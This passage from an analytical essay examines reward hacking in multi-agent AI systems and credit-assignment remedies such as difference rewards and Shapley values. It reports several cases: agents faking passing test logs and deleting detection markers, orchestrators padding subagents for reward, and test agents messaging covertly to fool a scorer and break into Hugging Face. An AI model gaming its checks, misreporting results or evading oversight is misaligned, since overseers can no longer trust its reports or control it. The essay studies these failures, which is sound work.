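Spot checks catch gross exaggeration with little work. If the orchestrator looks up one of the ten hotels again, it has a 70% chance of finding a guess, and checking two raises that to 93%. But if the subagent had guessed at only one hotel, two checks would find it only 20% of the time.

### Training an orchestrator to delegate

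Training can turn an occasional trick into a habit. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to run a swarm of subagents, and Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) names two ways this can go wrong. In *serial collapse*, the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. In *spurious parallelism*, it creates many subagents without meaningfully dividing the work.

The developers trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and training treated their reports as information from outside. The developers chose this design because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show which subagents did their jobs. Freezing the subagents avoids this credit assignment problem because training never updates them. It also prevents them from learning to exaggerate, but it leaves in place any tendency to exaggerate that they already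 have.

The orchestrator's reward was

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf,

where r_perf measures the quality of the final answer, r_parallel rewards the creation of subagents, and r_finish depends on how many of the assigned subtasks the subagents complete. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two additional rewards. The reward for creating subagents works against serial collapse, but by itself it would encourage spurious parallelism, so the developers added the reward for finishing.

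Some invented numbers show how the terms interact. The last three columns give the total reward for different weights.

| Plan | r_perf | r_parallel | r_finish | λ₁ = 0.3, λ₂ = 0 | Both 0.3 | Both 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Four subagents, work properly divided | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.19 | 0.80 |
| Ten subagents, vague tasks | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.65 |
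| Ten subagents, trivial tasks | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.65 |

With only the reward for creating subagents, vague delegation scores higher than a proper division of work. Adding the reward for finishing tasks corrects this, but an agent can still exploit the rewards by creating ten subagents with trivial tasks, which they will all finish. In this example, proper division scores highest only when the weights on both rewards are below about 0.21.

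Kimi Team closed this loophole by gradually reducing both weights to zero during training, so that eventually only the quality of the answer counted. The schedule matters because an orchestrator that has learned to add unnecessary agents needs time to unlearn it. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), which calls the same failure "pseudo-parallelism", the developers have not published the schedule.

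They also limited the orchestrator's time by counting *critical steps*. For each stage of a task, this count adds the main agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σ (main agent's steps + steps of the slowest subagent).

If four subagents take ten steps each, and the main agent takes one step to brief them and one to write up the answer, the total is 12, because only the longest-running subagent's steps count. If one subagent takes 37 of the 40 steps and the others take one each, the total is 39. Adding ten subagents that take one pointless step each to the first example would leave its total at 12. The limit therefore neither rewards nor penalises such padding, although somebody has to pay for the extra computing time.

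Other measures of teamwork would reward padding. *From Delegation to Coordination* defines speedup as the number of steps the same work would take in sequence, divided by the number on the critical path. The well-divided team has a speedup of 42/12, or 3.5, and adding the ten pointless subagents would raise it to 4.3. Speedup is a reasonable description of a team that is trying to save time, but it would make a poor reward by itself.

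*SwarmBench* (2026) compared several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number of subagents. Kimi K2.5's result could come from padding the swarm with unneeded subagents or from dividing the work badly. On searches across many sources, Kimi Team reports that the swarm was up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0%. Much of the delegation was therefore useful.

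In spurious parallelism, the whole system games its training reward. The orchestrator stays in charge throughout, and the surplus subagents exist because creating them earns it reward, not because any of them scored well. Serial collapse involves displacement but no gaming. The subagents lose their work because the orchestrator has settled for doing the job alone, even where dividing it well would give better results. Kimi Team's account of the method doesn't include how often either failure occurred.

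### Lazy agents

Training both members of a team brings back the credit assignment problem that Moonshot avoided. *ReMA* (2025) introduced a system in which a *meta-thinking* agent plans and gives instructions and a *reasoning* agent carries them out. The two take turns until they reach an answer. Training both was meant to make each agent good at its own role while working with the other.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the reasoning agent tended to become lazy. It often returned a blank or repeated what the meta-thinking agent had just told it, leaving its partner to solve the problem. To measure each agent's effect, they hid the text of one step from the model and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had a substantial effect before training, but afterward the reasoning agent's effect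 was much smaller than its partner's.

The measure is indirect, because a step that correctly confirms an earlier result may also change little. But the blank replies are hard to explain as useful confirmation.

When an exchange reaches the right answer, the system gives every turn the same credit, whichever agent took it. It also divides the training signal by the number of turns, T, so that long exchanges don't dominate. If one exchange reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short one and 1/6 in the long one, so training reinforces each step of the short exchange three times as strongly. Early in training, exchanges with a lazy agent consistently took fewer turns, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that dividing by T favoured laziness.

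When both answers are wrong, the researchers' formula gives a turn in the short exchange a larger weight, so training discourages it more, not less as they claim. The bias towards brevity should therefore depend on how often the team succeeds, and it can't be the full explanation for the laziness. When the researchers removed the division by T, laziness decreased but did not disappear.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0% and the trained pair 74.4%. This three-question difference could easily be chance. Telling the agents not to give trivial replies brought the score to 75.6%. Laziness did not clearly make the pair worse than it was before training, but the pair's training did not improve its score.

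*Orchestration Traces* classes this kind of failure as free-riding, because the idle agent receives as much credit as the one that did the work. It is not internal reward hacking, because the lazy role lost influence over the answer even though it received half the credit, and the dominant role gained influence by doing the work. The two roles were also one network with different instructions, so no separate model was exploiting a partner. The habit of leaving the work to the other role spread partly because of a flaw in the training formula.

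### Decorative research and overstated reports

An agent can also do visible work that has no effect on its answer. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied research agents that search the web and other sources before they answer. Designers commonly train such agents with a reward of the form

R = λ R_format + (1 − λ) R_answer,

where R_format checks that the agent used its tools in the correct format, R_answer checks the final answer, and λ is the weight on format. Neither term checks whether the agent used what it found. An agent that already knows the answer can run a search, ignore the results and receive the full reward. Ma and colleagues call this *tool-call hacking*.

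One sign of internal reward hacking is that the agent keeps returning to the same few tools. As training went on, the DeepResearcher system concentrated its calls on fewer of the available tools, though that could also happen because one tool was the best. A more direct test is to change the meaning of the search results and see whether the agent's answer changes. If it doesn't, the agent wasn't using the results.

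In this case the whole system games its reward, since a single agent both searches and answers. But the same test would work on a team. An orchestrator rewarded for consulting others could call subagents and ignore their reports, and a subagent judged on how well sourced its report is could cite pages that played no part in its conclusions. Changing a subagent's report and checking whether the final answer changes would expose the first behavior, while exposing the second would require changing the pages the subagent reads and checking whether its conclusions change.

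Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that passes only the tests it will face, or playing down problems in their results. It uses the term "Potemkin work" for work that looks good but isn't. According to the essay, such work will probably do the most harm in fields like safety research, where checking a result can be as hard as producing it. Experiments that improve a model's measured abilities are easier to check.

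The essay also acknowledges other possible causes of a poor report. A model may lack good methods for work that nobody graded during its training, or may not try very hard. An overstated report that wins influence is internal reward hacking whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A better check will change the behavior of a subagent that aims at its score, but a subagent that doesn't know how to do the work will just fail the check.

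### Models that grade or rewrite themselves

Many systems use one language model to write and another to judge, or the same model for both. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this setup with essays. A writer model revised an essay over several rounds in response to a judge model's comments and ratings, and people rated the same essays. The judge's ratings kept rising, while the human ratings levelled off or fell. No training took place between rounds, so this gap came entirely from the conversation. The size of the gap depended on the size of the model and on how much of the conversation the writer and judge shared.

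These experiments used models that are now long out of date, so they give little indication of how large the drift would be today. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a weak model. If the writer and judge have the same blind spots, a revision that exploits one of them will get a higher score from the judge. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in the same year that language models can rate their own text higher than text by others, even when people consider the two equally good.

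The essay system fits the definition of internal reward hacking if we treat each draft as a part and the judge's rating as its internal criterion, because a revision that raises the rating without improving the essay becomes the basis of the next round. But neither the writer nor the judge gains influence over the other.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, applies the same idea to an agent's own code. It keeps an archive of coding agents and repeatedly picks one, favoring those that score well, to write a modified version of itself. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it still works. On a benchmark of real programming problems, the best score rose from 20% to 50%.

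Some of its agents claimed to have run tests they had never run. They wrote false logs in which the tests passed, and later steps used those logs as evidence that the code worked. The developers then asked the system to fix this, and scored each version with a function that checked the logs for special markers recording real tool use. One version removed the markers, which left the function with nothing to detect, and got a perfect score while still inventing results.

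This is one of the clearest modern counterparts to Eurisko's rule H59. The archive is the agent, its versions are the parts, and a version's score affects how often it becomes a parent. The version that removed the markers raised its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which improved its chances of leaving descendants. As in Eurisko, this was possible because the parts could edit the record the system used to judge them. The developers found the problem by reading the code. It is a single known example from a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such gaming occurs.

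### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages. Over five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

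Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. Within hours they had found a shortcut that would have worked on any of the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read a record of their actions and disqualify them for using it. They spent most of the following days trying to fool this check, which METR understands OpenAI did not run.

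Agents targeted Hugging Face to look for information about how the scorer worked. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and recorded every motive that appeared in their reasoning.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
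| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A chance to restart the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the scorer appeared to be the main motive, but METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. Its three investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read, so, like the orchestrator, they gave much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

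Recruitment depended heavily on a few coordinators. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. It also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little working time left and asked them to run experiments that could ruin their chances. A recruiter told one hesitating agent that its score was already lost, but the results would help hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the agent weighed an urge to keep its remaining time against its earlier promise and decided to keep the promise. METR could not confirm that it went ahead.

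Another agent, which still had plenty of time left, agreed to a similar request after concluding that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment backed out of its own because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the value of what the others would learn. Even so, METR noticed no free-riding, and most of the agents shared what they found even when it could not help with their own task.

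Whether this was internal reward hacking depends on what we count as the agent. OpenAI launched the instances as separate agents with no common task, and nothing in the test divided control among them. If we count each instance as an agent, each tried to pass its test by defeating the test's purpose, which is attempted specification gaming by many agents that helped one another.

The agents on the message board gradually developed a common aim, coordinators who assigned work, and rules for pausing or vetoing a plan, all of which the separate runs had lacked. An agent that made the decisive advance into Hugging Face's systems quickly became one of the leaders of the attack, while the earlier coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20% to about 5%. If we treat the board as one agent whose goal was to fool the scorer, its parts gained influence by serving that goal. Several gave up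 their own scores for it, which is the opposite of what a part does when it games the criteria for influence.

But it had little control over its parts. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Two others forecast when faults in their computing environment would recur. One forecast, based on the gap between two earlier waves of faults, persuaded some agents to hurry their plans, but no fault came at the predicted time. These forecasts are the closest thing to internal reward hacking on the board, because overconfident reports changed what other agents did. However, METR doesn't describe either forecaster as seeking influence, and other agents soon rejected one of the forecasts.

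We can also treat OpenAI's whole test as the system, with accurate measurement of the models' skill as its goal. A false pass would then undermine that goal. But a test that only records scores gives a successful run no further influence, so it lacks the feedback that the definition requires. Training would provide that feedback. METR notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had also used unsanctioned message boards during training since May, but the investigation did not cover that period. If training rewarded runs that benefited from such a board, it could have made agents more likely to use one.

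Training could even have strengthened the self-sacrifice, because these agents were often copies of the same model. When a volunteer helps a hundred copies pass, training reinforces what those copies did, and they share the volunteer's weights and its readiness to volunteer. Selection among separate individuals would work against self-sacrifice, because an agent that gives up its own score earns no reward for that run. Nobody has shown that training strengthened the behaviour, and METR did not study how it arose.

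### Motives that spread through shared memory

Redwood Research's essay also speculates that an ambitious goal could spread between instances of a model. One instance might happen to adopt the goal in the middle of a task and pass it on through a shared memory, a common workspace or later training on its output, so the goal would need to arise only once. As a modest real example, the essay cites Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which for a time often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. The essay describes this trait as spreading like a meme.

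How far a goal would spread depends on how many instances read each note about it and how often they pass it on. If four later instances read each note, and each has a 30% chance of writing a similar one, each note leads to 1.2 new ones on average. After 20 rounds, one note has become about 38, through the same compounding that the replicator equation describes. With three readers instead of four, each note leads to only 0.9 new ones, and the goal will probably die out. A small change in who can read the memory may therefore determine whether the goal spreads.

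A shared memory could also contain parts that game their criteria. If a system shows each new instance the notes that earlier instances opened most often, a note that begins "read this before anything else" will rise to the top even if it is useless, and it will push better notes out of sight. The note is the part, and how often it is opened is its internal criterion. This would be internal reward hacking by selection, which doesn't require any instance to have a bad motive.

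The essay also gives a reason to expect less spreading. A model that pursues only the reward for its current task has little reason to help another instance, and would report one for misbehaving if doing so earned reward. The July incident is evidence against relying on this, because the agents helped one another somewhat to their own disadvantage, even though they were trying hard to pass their own tests.

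It is less clear that motives spread among the agents. Most of those METR studied wanted to get past the scorer, and many were already looking for a way to cheat when they found the board. Agents with the same weights and the same kind of impossible task would tend to want the same things even without contact. They clearly did pick up methods, assignments and the false belief about the scorer from one another.

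The history of the board allows a rough comparison between practices that new agents develop independently and those they learn from earlier agents. On 6 July, before the main test began, OpenAI replaced the system through which earlier agents had been leaving messages, and says that this erased all the messages. New agents started the next day. By the evening of 8 July they had set up two message boards, about five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. Because the earlier messages were gone, the tendency to build a board must have come from the models and their situation. In contrast, later agents learned from the board how to sign messages to prevent impersonation, a method that one agent had introduced on 13 July.

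## Rewarding parts for what they add to the whole

Some designs each block one way a part can game its score: a protected meta-level keeps rules from rewriting the score, conservation of money keeps traders from getting rich by trading in circles, and accuracy-based fitness keeps an overgeneral rule from benefiting from its average payoff. A more ambitious approach is to find a criterion that no part can raise by its own action unless the external goal rises too.

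Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, gave such a criterion a formal definition. A system is *factored* if, for every part i and any two behaviours b and b′ of that part,

c_i(b′) ≥ c_i(b) if and only if U(b′) ≥ U(b).

The two cases initially differ only in part i, but the comparison includes everything that follows from that difference. A part's score under a *factored criterion* therefore rises only when U rises, which rules out internal reward hacking as defined earlier. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives a looser definition, in which the whole system benefits whenever the part's score increases. A constant score would meet this definition but not the formal one, which also requires the score to rise when the part does more good.

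The simplest factored criterion is U itself, given to every part. But each part's score then depends on what all the others do, so in a team of a hundred, it is hard to tell from a part's score whether its own action improved the result.

### The difference reward

The *difference reward* removes much of this noise. It compares the actual result with the result if part i had taken some default action, such as doing nothing:

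D_i = U(a_i, a_₋i) − U(d_i, a_₋i).

Here a_i is the part's action, d_i is the default, and a_₋i stands for the actions of all the other parts. If part i switches from b to b′, the subtracted term stays the same, so

D_i(b′) − D_i(b) = U(b′, a_₋i) − U(b, a_₋i).

The part's score changes by exactly as much as U does. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert state the general result that a part's criterion remains factored if we subtract from it any quantity that depends only on the other parts.

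Suppose the mail assistant's default is to ignore a request, which never leads to a meeting. Rule A then earns 0.8 per request for offering a time and Rule B earns 0.3 for sending a holding reply, so the better rule now scores higher.

Wolpert and colleagues tested the idea on a puzzle about a bar that is no fun when empty or overcrowded. Every week, 168 simulated people each chose one of seven nights to go. In one version only one night counted, and if x people came that night, U for the week was 7x e^(−x/6), which is highest when six people come. The table shows how a seventh person would score under three criteria.

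| Criterion | Score for staying away | Score for coming | Result in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's value | 0 | 2.18 | Got worse over time |
| U itself | 15.45 | 15.26 | Best result after 1,250 weeks |
| Difference reward | 0 | −0.19 | Best result about five times sooner |

Equal shares reward the seventh person for coming even though U falls, and they still reward the eighth and the hundredth. The shares add up to U, so any change that raised everybody's share would also raise U. But a person can still gain by doing something that lowers the others' shares.

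When all seven nights counted, the people scored by difference rewards found an odd but optimal arrangement. Six came on each of six nights, and the other 132 all came on the seventh, which kept the first six nights from being overcrowded.

A factored criterion ranks the possible behaviours of one part, but it does not necessarily rank different parts fairly. An agent that hands out influence needs a criterion that does both. Suppose Rule A's default is silence, but Rule B's is an insult that also loses the owner a meeting already in her diary. Rule B now scores 0.3 − (−1) = 1.3 per request, more than Rule A, although each rule's score is still factored.

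*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) acknowledges that choosing a default can be difficult. One alternative, the *aristocrat utility*, takes the actual result and subtracts the average result over all the actions the part might have taken, weighted by how often it takes them. In Tumer and Wolpert's experiment, parts had to choose a subset of faulty devices whose errors cancelled out. With 1,000 devices, parts trained on the aristocrat utility beat a simple search by up to a factor of twenty. But a part's aristocrat utility averages zero over its own usual behaviour, however good or bad that behaviour is. The agent therefore can't use it to decide which part deserves more control, although it can be used to teach a part which of its actions are best.

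### Estimating what would have happened

A difference reward would have given Eurisko's rule H59 no credit, because the other rules would have made the same discoveries without it. But calculating that reward requires finding out what would have happened without each rule, and Lenat could hardly have repeated Eurisko's long war-game runs with each rule removed in turn.

The comparison is easier in a simulator that can return to an earlier moment. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained eight simulated firefighting units (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft). After each step, the simulator replayed it with the same random events but without one unit's treatment of the fire, and rewarded that unit for the burning it had prevented. The final burn score, a measure of how long the land burned, was 20.9%, compared with 26.6%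 when all units shared one reward. These difference rewards also did better in all eight paired runs than a reward for treating land close to the fire, which rewards both crews when two wet the same spot.

When replay is impossible, researchers often train a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each action. Moghaddasi's critics predicted the team's results well but gave individual actions between 9 and 42 times as much credit as replay did. Units that learned from such a critic did no better than units trained on a shared reward. Chance affects the result of a fire far more than any one action does, so a critic can predict the total accurately and still give a very inaccurate estimate of one unit's contribution.

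Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, applied difference rewards to pairs of language-model agents. One agent, the Thinker, reasons about a mathematics problem, and the other, the Solver, writes the answer. To score the Thinker, they also had the Solver answer alone. If the Solver's answer alone is correct, the Thinker gets no credit, so it can't be rewarded for doing nothing. They couldn't score the Solver the same way, because without it there is no answer.

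On MATH500, pairs trained with this method scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher than pairs trained on a shared reward, across four base models. Results elsewhere were mixed. On one smaller test, one model's score rose from 25% to 35% while another's fell from 57.5% to 45%. The new method also used more computation, so even the MATH500 gains may not be due to better credit alone.

Li and colleagues also tried a method that takes less compute, in which the agents rate themselves and each other. An agent that overrates itself gains if the answer is right but takes a larger share of the penalty if it is wrong. The ratings can change an agent's reward by at most about 0.2, while the answer itself is worth 1 or −1, so inflated ratings can't make up for a wrong answer.

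### Redundant parts and the Shapley value

Difference rewards can undervalue parts that can replace one another. Suppose either of two parts can produce a result worth 10 by itself, and having both adds nothing more. Removing just one leaves the result at 10, so each has a difference reward of 0. An agent that dropped every part with a difference reward of 0 would drop both and produce nothing.

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it raises U when it joins the agent, taken over every order in which the parts could join one at a time. In the example, whichever part joins first contributes 10 and the other contributes 0, so each has a Shapley value of 5.

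Shapley values always add up to the total gain. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) calls this property efficiency and applies it to a sequence of actions. Calculating the values exactly takes a lot of computation because the agent needs to know what every subset of its parts would achieve, and twenty parts have 1,048,576 subsets. Li and colleagues chose the simpler comparison partly to avoid this computation. Sampling only some of the orders in which parts can be added takes less computation but adds error.

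The Shapley value is also not factored. Suppose parts 1 and 2 each produce nothing alone but produce 10 together. Part 1's Shapley value is the average of the 0 it adds alone and the 10 it adds to part 2, which is 5. Part 1 then changes its methods so that it can produce 6 alone but only 8 with part 2. Its Shapley value rises to 7 while U falls from 10 to 8. Its difference reward would have fallen from 10 to 8 along with U.

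### A part that disables its backup

Under a poorly designed difference reward, a part can also gain by sabotaging another. Suppose one of the two parts that can each produce 10 alone, part 1, disables part 2 beforehand, and the agent calculates part 1's reward by removing part 1 only at the end. The result is 10 with part 1 and now 0 without it, so part 1's reward has risen from 0 to 10, although the agent produces no more than before and has lost its backup.

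If each part fails one time in ten, independently of the other, the sabotage lowers the agent's average output from 9.9 to 9. It also raises part 1's difference reward from 0.9 to 9.

The proof that difference rewards are factored holds only if the subtracted term does not depend on part 1. Here the term does depend on part 1, because part 1 had already changed what part 2 could do. An agent could fix this by rerunning the task from before the sabotage, with part 1 inactive throughout. Part 2 would then still work in the comparison, so part 1 would gain nothing by disabling it.

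Wolpert and colleagues offer a fix that doesn't require a rerun. They prove that the criterion is factored if the comparison resets everything part 1 could affect, including part 2, to values chosen in advance. If those values make both parts idle, the subtracted term is always 0, so part 1 earns 9.9 by leaving part 2 alone and 9 by disabling it. The reset values don't have to describe a situation that could really have happened. But the designer has to know everything each part could affect, and the more a part can affect, the closer its reward comes to U itself, with all its noise.

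The wildfire reward has a similar gap, because each replay starts from a fire that the unit's earlier actions helped shape. A crew could let a fire grow and then earn more by fighting it. The lower burn scores suggest this was not a serious problem in Moghaddasi's experiment, but a more capable planner might do it.

Even a correct difference reward measures the contribution of only one part at a time. Suppose the two redundant parts never fail, and they agree to change so that each needs the other and together they produce only 9. Removing either part would now reduce U to 0, so each part's reward rises from 0 to 9 while U falls from 10 to 9. Neither part could have gained by making this change alone. As in the artificial markets, parts that can coordinate may game a rule that works when each part acts alone.

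The agent must also measure U, and an error in that measurement reaches every part. If it uses M = U + e, where e is the error, part i's difference reward becomes

D_i + e(a_i, a_₋i) − e(d_i, a_₋i),

and the part can gain by increasing the error. If a grader overrates long answers, every part that can lengthen the answer has a reason to do so. A part that corrects the grader's favourite mistake may even receive a negative reward. Dividing credit correctly prevents a part from exploiting the agent's accounting, but the parts still work together towards whatever the agent measures.

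### Coalitions of subagents

A subagent may resist a bad score, lie about its abilities or strike deals, so how the agent makes decisions matters as well as how it scores its subagents. Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, treats an agent as a coalition whose members compete and cooperate, and may themselves be coalitions.

A common way to combine several sets of preferences is to maximise a weighted sum of them. Ngo considers this too inflexible. If Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, the combined agent gives all of it to whoever has the greater weight. If the weights are equal, every way of dividing the cake scores the same. Alice and Bob also each have a reason to lie about what they want.

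Ngo therefore looks for *incentive-compatible* procedures, in which each member does best by following the rules honestly. When one person cuts a cake and another chooses a slice, the cutter has a reason to cut evenly. He proposes different procedures for different kinds of disagreement:

- For predictions, a market lets subagents bet against claims they think are wrong.
- For actions, subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and then collect the resulting reward, so exaggerating a plan's value costs them money.
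- For values, where no later event can reveal who was right, subagents vote. One method picks an option at random, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

An auction can still pay for the wrong thing, as happened in the artificial markets, and a forecaster can still profit by making its forecast come true. Ngo himself notes that random voting encourages members to start from extreme positions if they expect to bargain.

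Ngo asks what would make subagents keep an agreement that nobody enforces in *Coalitional agency*, an earlier statement of the idea that he calls "speculative and vague". A later, more knowledgeable version of the agent may want to break a foolish promise. He tentatively suggests that an agent that breaks its past promises gives its future self reason to break its present ones. He also worries that letting many subagents influence every decision could gradually make the whole agent dysfunctional, as happens in some large organisations.

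One critic argued that such coalitions are unstable because the members could pick one member at random to rule. Ngo replied that choosing a random leader is far from the best available bargain. He conceded that coalitions can collapse into rule by one member, as countries can fall into dictatorship, but argued that dictatorships tend to lose ground to other countries.

Whether choosing a leader at random is worse for the members than sharing depends on what they want. Suppose two subagents divide 100 units of a resource, and each values x units at √x. An equal split gives each a value of 7.1, while giving everything to the winner of a coin toss gives each an average of only 5. But if each values the units in proportion to their number, both arrangements give each an average of 50, and Ngo's first reply fails. His historical reply is also open to doubt because, as another commenter pointed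 out, democracies became dominant only from the eighteenth century and might not remain so.

A comment under *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post written under Ngo's mentorship, describes another route to collapse. A person with a hangover may resolve to stop drinking, and the desire to party is too short-sighted to counter that resolution. Over time, far-sighted motives should therefore drive out short-sighted ones. The commenter admits that people still party for years, perhaps because advertising and friends keep reviving the desire.

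The post also cites its author's earlier suggestion that inconsistent preferences might protect an agent against internal reward hacking. For example, the agent could choose which of several goals to act on each time it makes a decision. If it acted on each of five goals equally often, a part that looked perfect by one goal and useless by the rest would control only a fifth of the decisions.

### Management or trust

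The writer plex focuses more on how much freedom a subagent should have. Suppose a process that wants caffeine starts another process to fetch coffee. If the coffee machine is broken and the parent process settles for tea, the coffee process should stop rather than make the person go to a café or sabotage the plan for tea. The manager of a *managed* subagent can block some of its options, inspect it, alter it or shut it down. A *trusted* subagent needs fewer controls because the agent selected it for qualities such as honesty and willingness to accept correction.

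plex sees these as ends of a scale and claims that close management makes subagents weaker. To keep a subagent away from a few forbidden actions, a manager often has to rule out many useful ones, and a process that others keep interrupting is hard to build on. This claim rests on plex's own observations, with no experiment to show how large the loss is.

Selecting for trust can also be gamed, because apparent trustworthiness is another internal criterion. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are untrustworthy, and a test passes every trustworthy candidate and one in ten of the untrustworthy ones. About 1% of those who pass will be untrustworthy. But if gaming raises their scores and the agent copies high scorers, even that 1% can soon take over, as the replicator equation showed. An agent that relies on trust would therefore need to keep checking its parts, which is a form of management.

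### A theory that covers every level

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Hierarchical Agency* that we lack the mathematics to settle such questions. He compares the situation to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers understood a lot about strategy but had no common theory. He wants a theory that describes an agent and its subagents with the same kind of mathematical object, represents their goals and beliefs, and can cover real conflicts between levels, including those in which the whole gains control at its members' expense.

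The first condition excludes theories in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because a contract is not an agent. Kulveit would also like the theory to express what it means for an agent to treat its subagents kindly. He says some people seem to run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while he tries to get his own desires to cooperate.

Such a theory could help with internal reward hacking. For example, we had to treat two colluding rules as one part without a general test for when a group counts as one. A critical review of Kulveit's essay agrees that this question needs an answer but questions whether a theory of hierarchy is the way to get it. In its small model, two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss, we can explain each player's choice as an attempt to win a guessing game. But no goal for the pair would make two tosses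 its single best choice, so by the review's test the pair is not an agent.

### Protectors in the human mind

Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy, treats the mind as a group of parts, some of which protect the person from painful memories. Kaj Sotala's *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* uses an imaginary robot to illustrate how such protectors could arise. After the robot burns itself on a stove, a *fear model* learns to raise an alarm near stoves. *Managers* then learn to block actions that would set off the alarm, and *firefighters* learn to silence it once it starts. The parts compete for the robot's attention by voting, and a strong alarm brings many votes.

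Sotala points out that managers and firefighters can be subject to Goodhart's law, because the alarm can be silent while the robot is still unsafe. A manager may stop the robot from thinking about a danger, which prevents it from planning. A firefighter may fix the robot's attention on attractive pictures, which quiets the fear but keeps the robot from making breakfast. Here the alarm's silence is the internal criterion and the robot's welfare is the external goal. If a protector gains more control by silencing the alarm, this is internal reward hacking.

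A part can game the criteria that give it influence without scheming. In *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”* (2022), Sotala discusses a patient who has a part that confuses him whenever he thinks about something unpleasant. Sotala suspects that confusion once happened to relieve the discomfort and that the brain learned to repeat it, which would be gaming by selection. He regards such parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times, more than metaphors but less than complete minds.

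All of this is speculative. Sotala wrote that the robot only shows how something like the therapy's model could be true, and that he had found little peer-reviewed evidence for the therapy beyond a few pilot studies. The robot is a toy example that he designed to produce these parts, so their appearance in it is not independent evidence that people have them.

As a test case, though, it reveals a difficulty for difference rewards. To score a manager correctly, the robot would have to know what would have happened if the manager had let it approach the stove. But if the manager always keeps the robot away, the robot never finds out. A mistaken fear can therefore last indefinitely, just as an agent never corrects a low estimate of the value of a part it has stopped using.

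The robot example also gives some support to plex's view, since a manager that blocks every thought of a danger blocks both useful and harmful thoughts. Ngo's voting would not help by itself, because the fear already has most of the votes. In Sotala's account of therapy, a protector relaxes when the patient brings the old memory into awareness, where other parts of the mind can supply evidence that the danger has passed or that a better response exists. He says he doesn't fully understand how this works.
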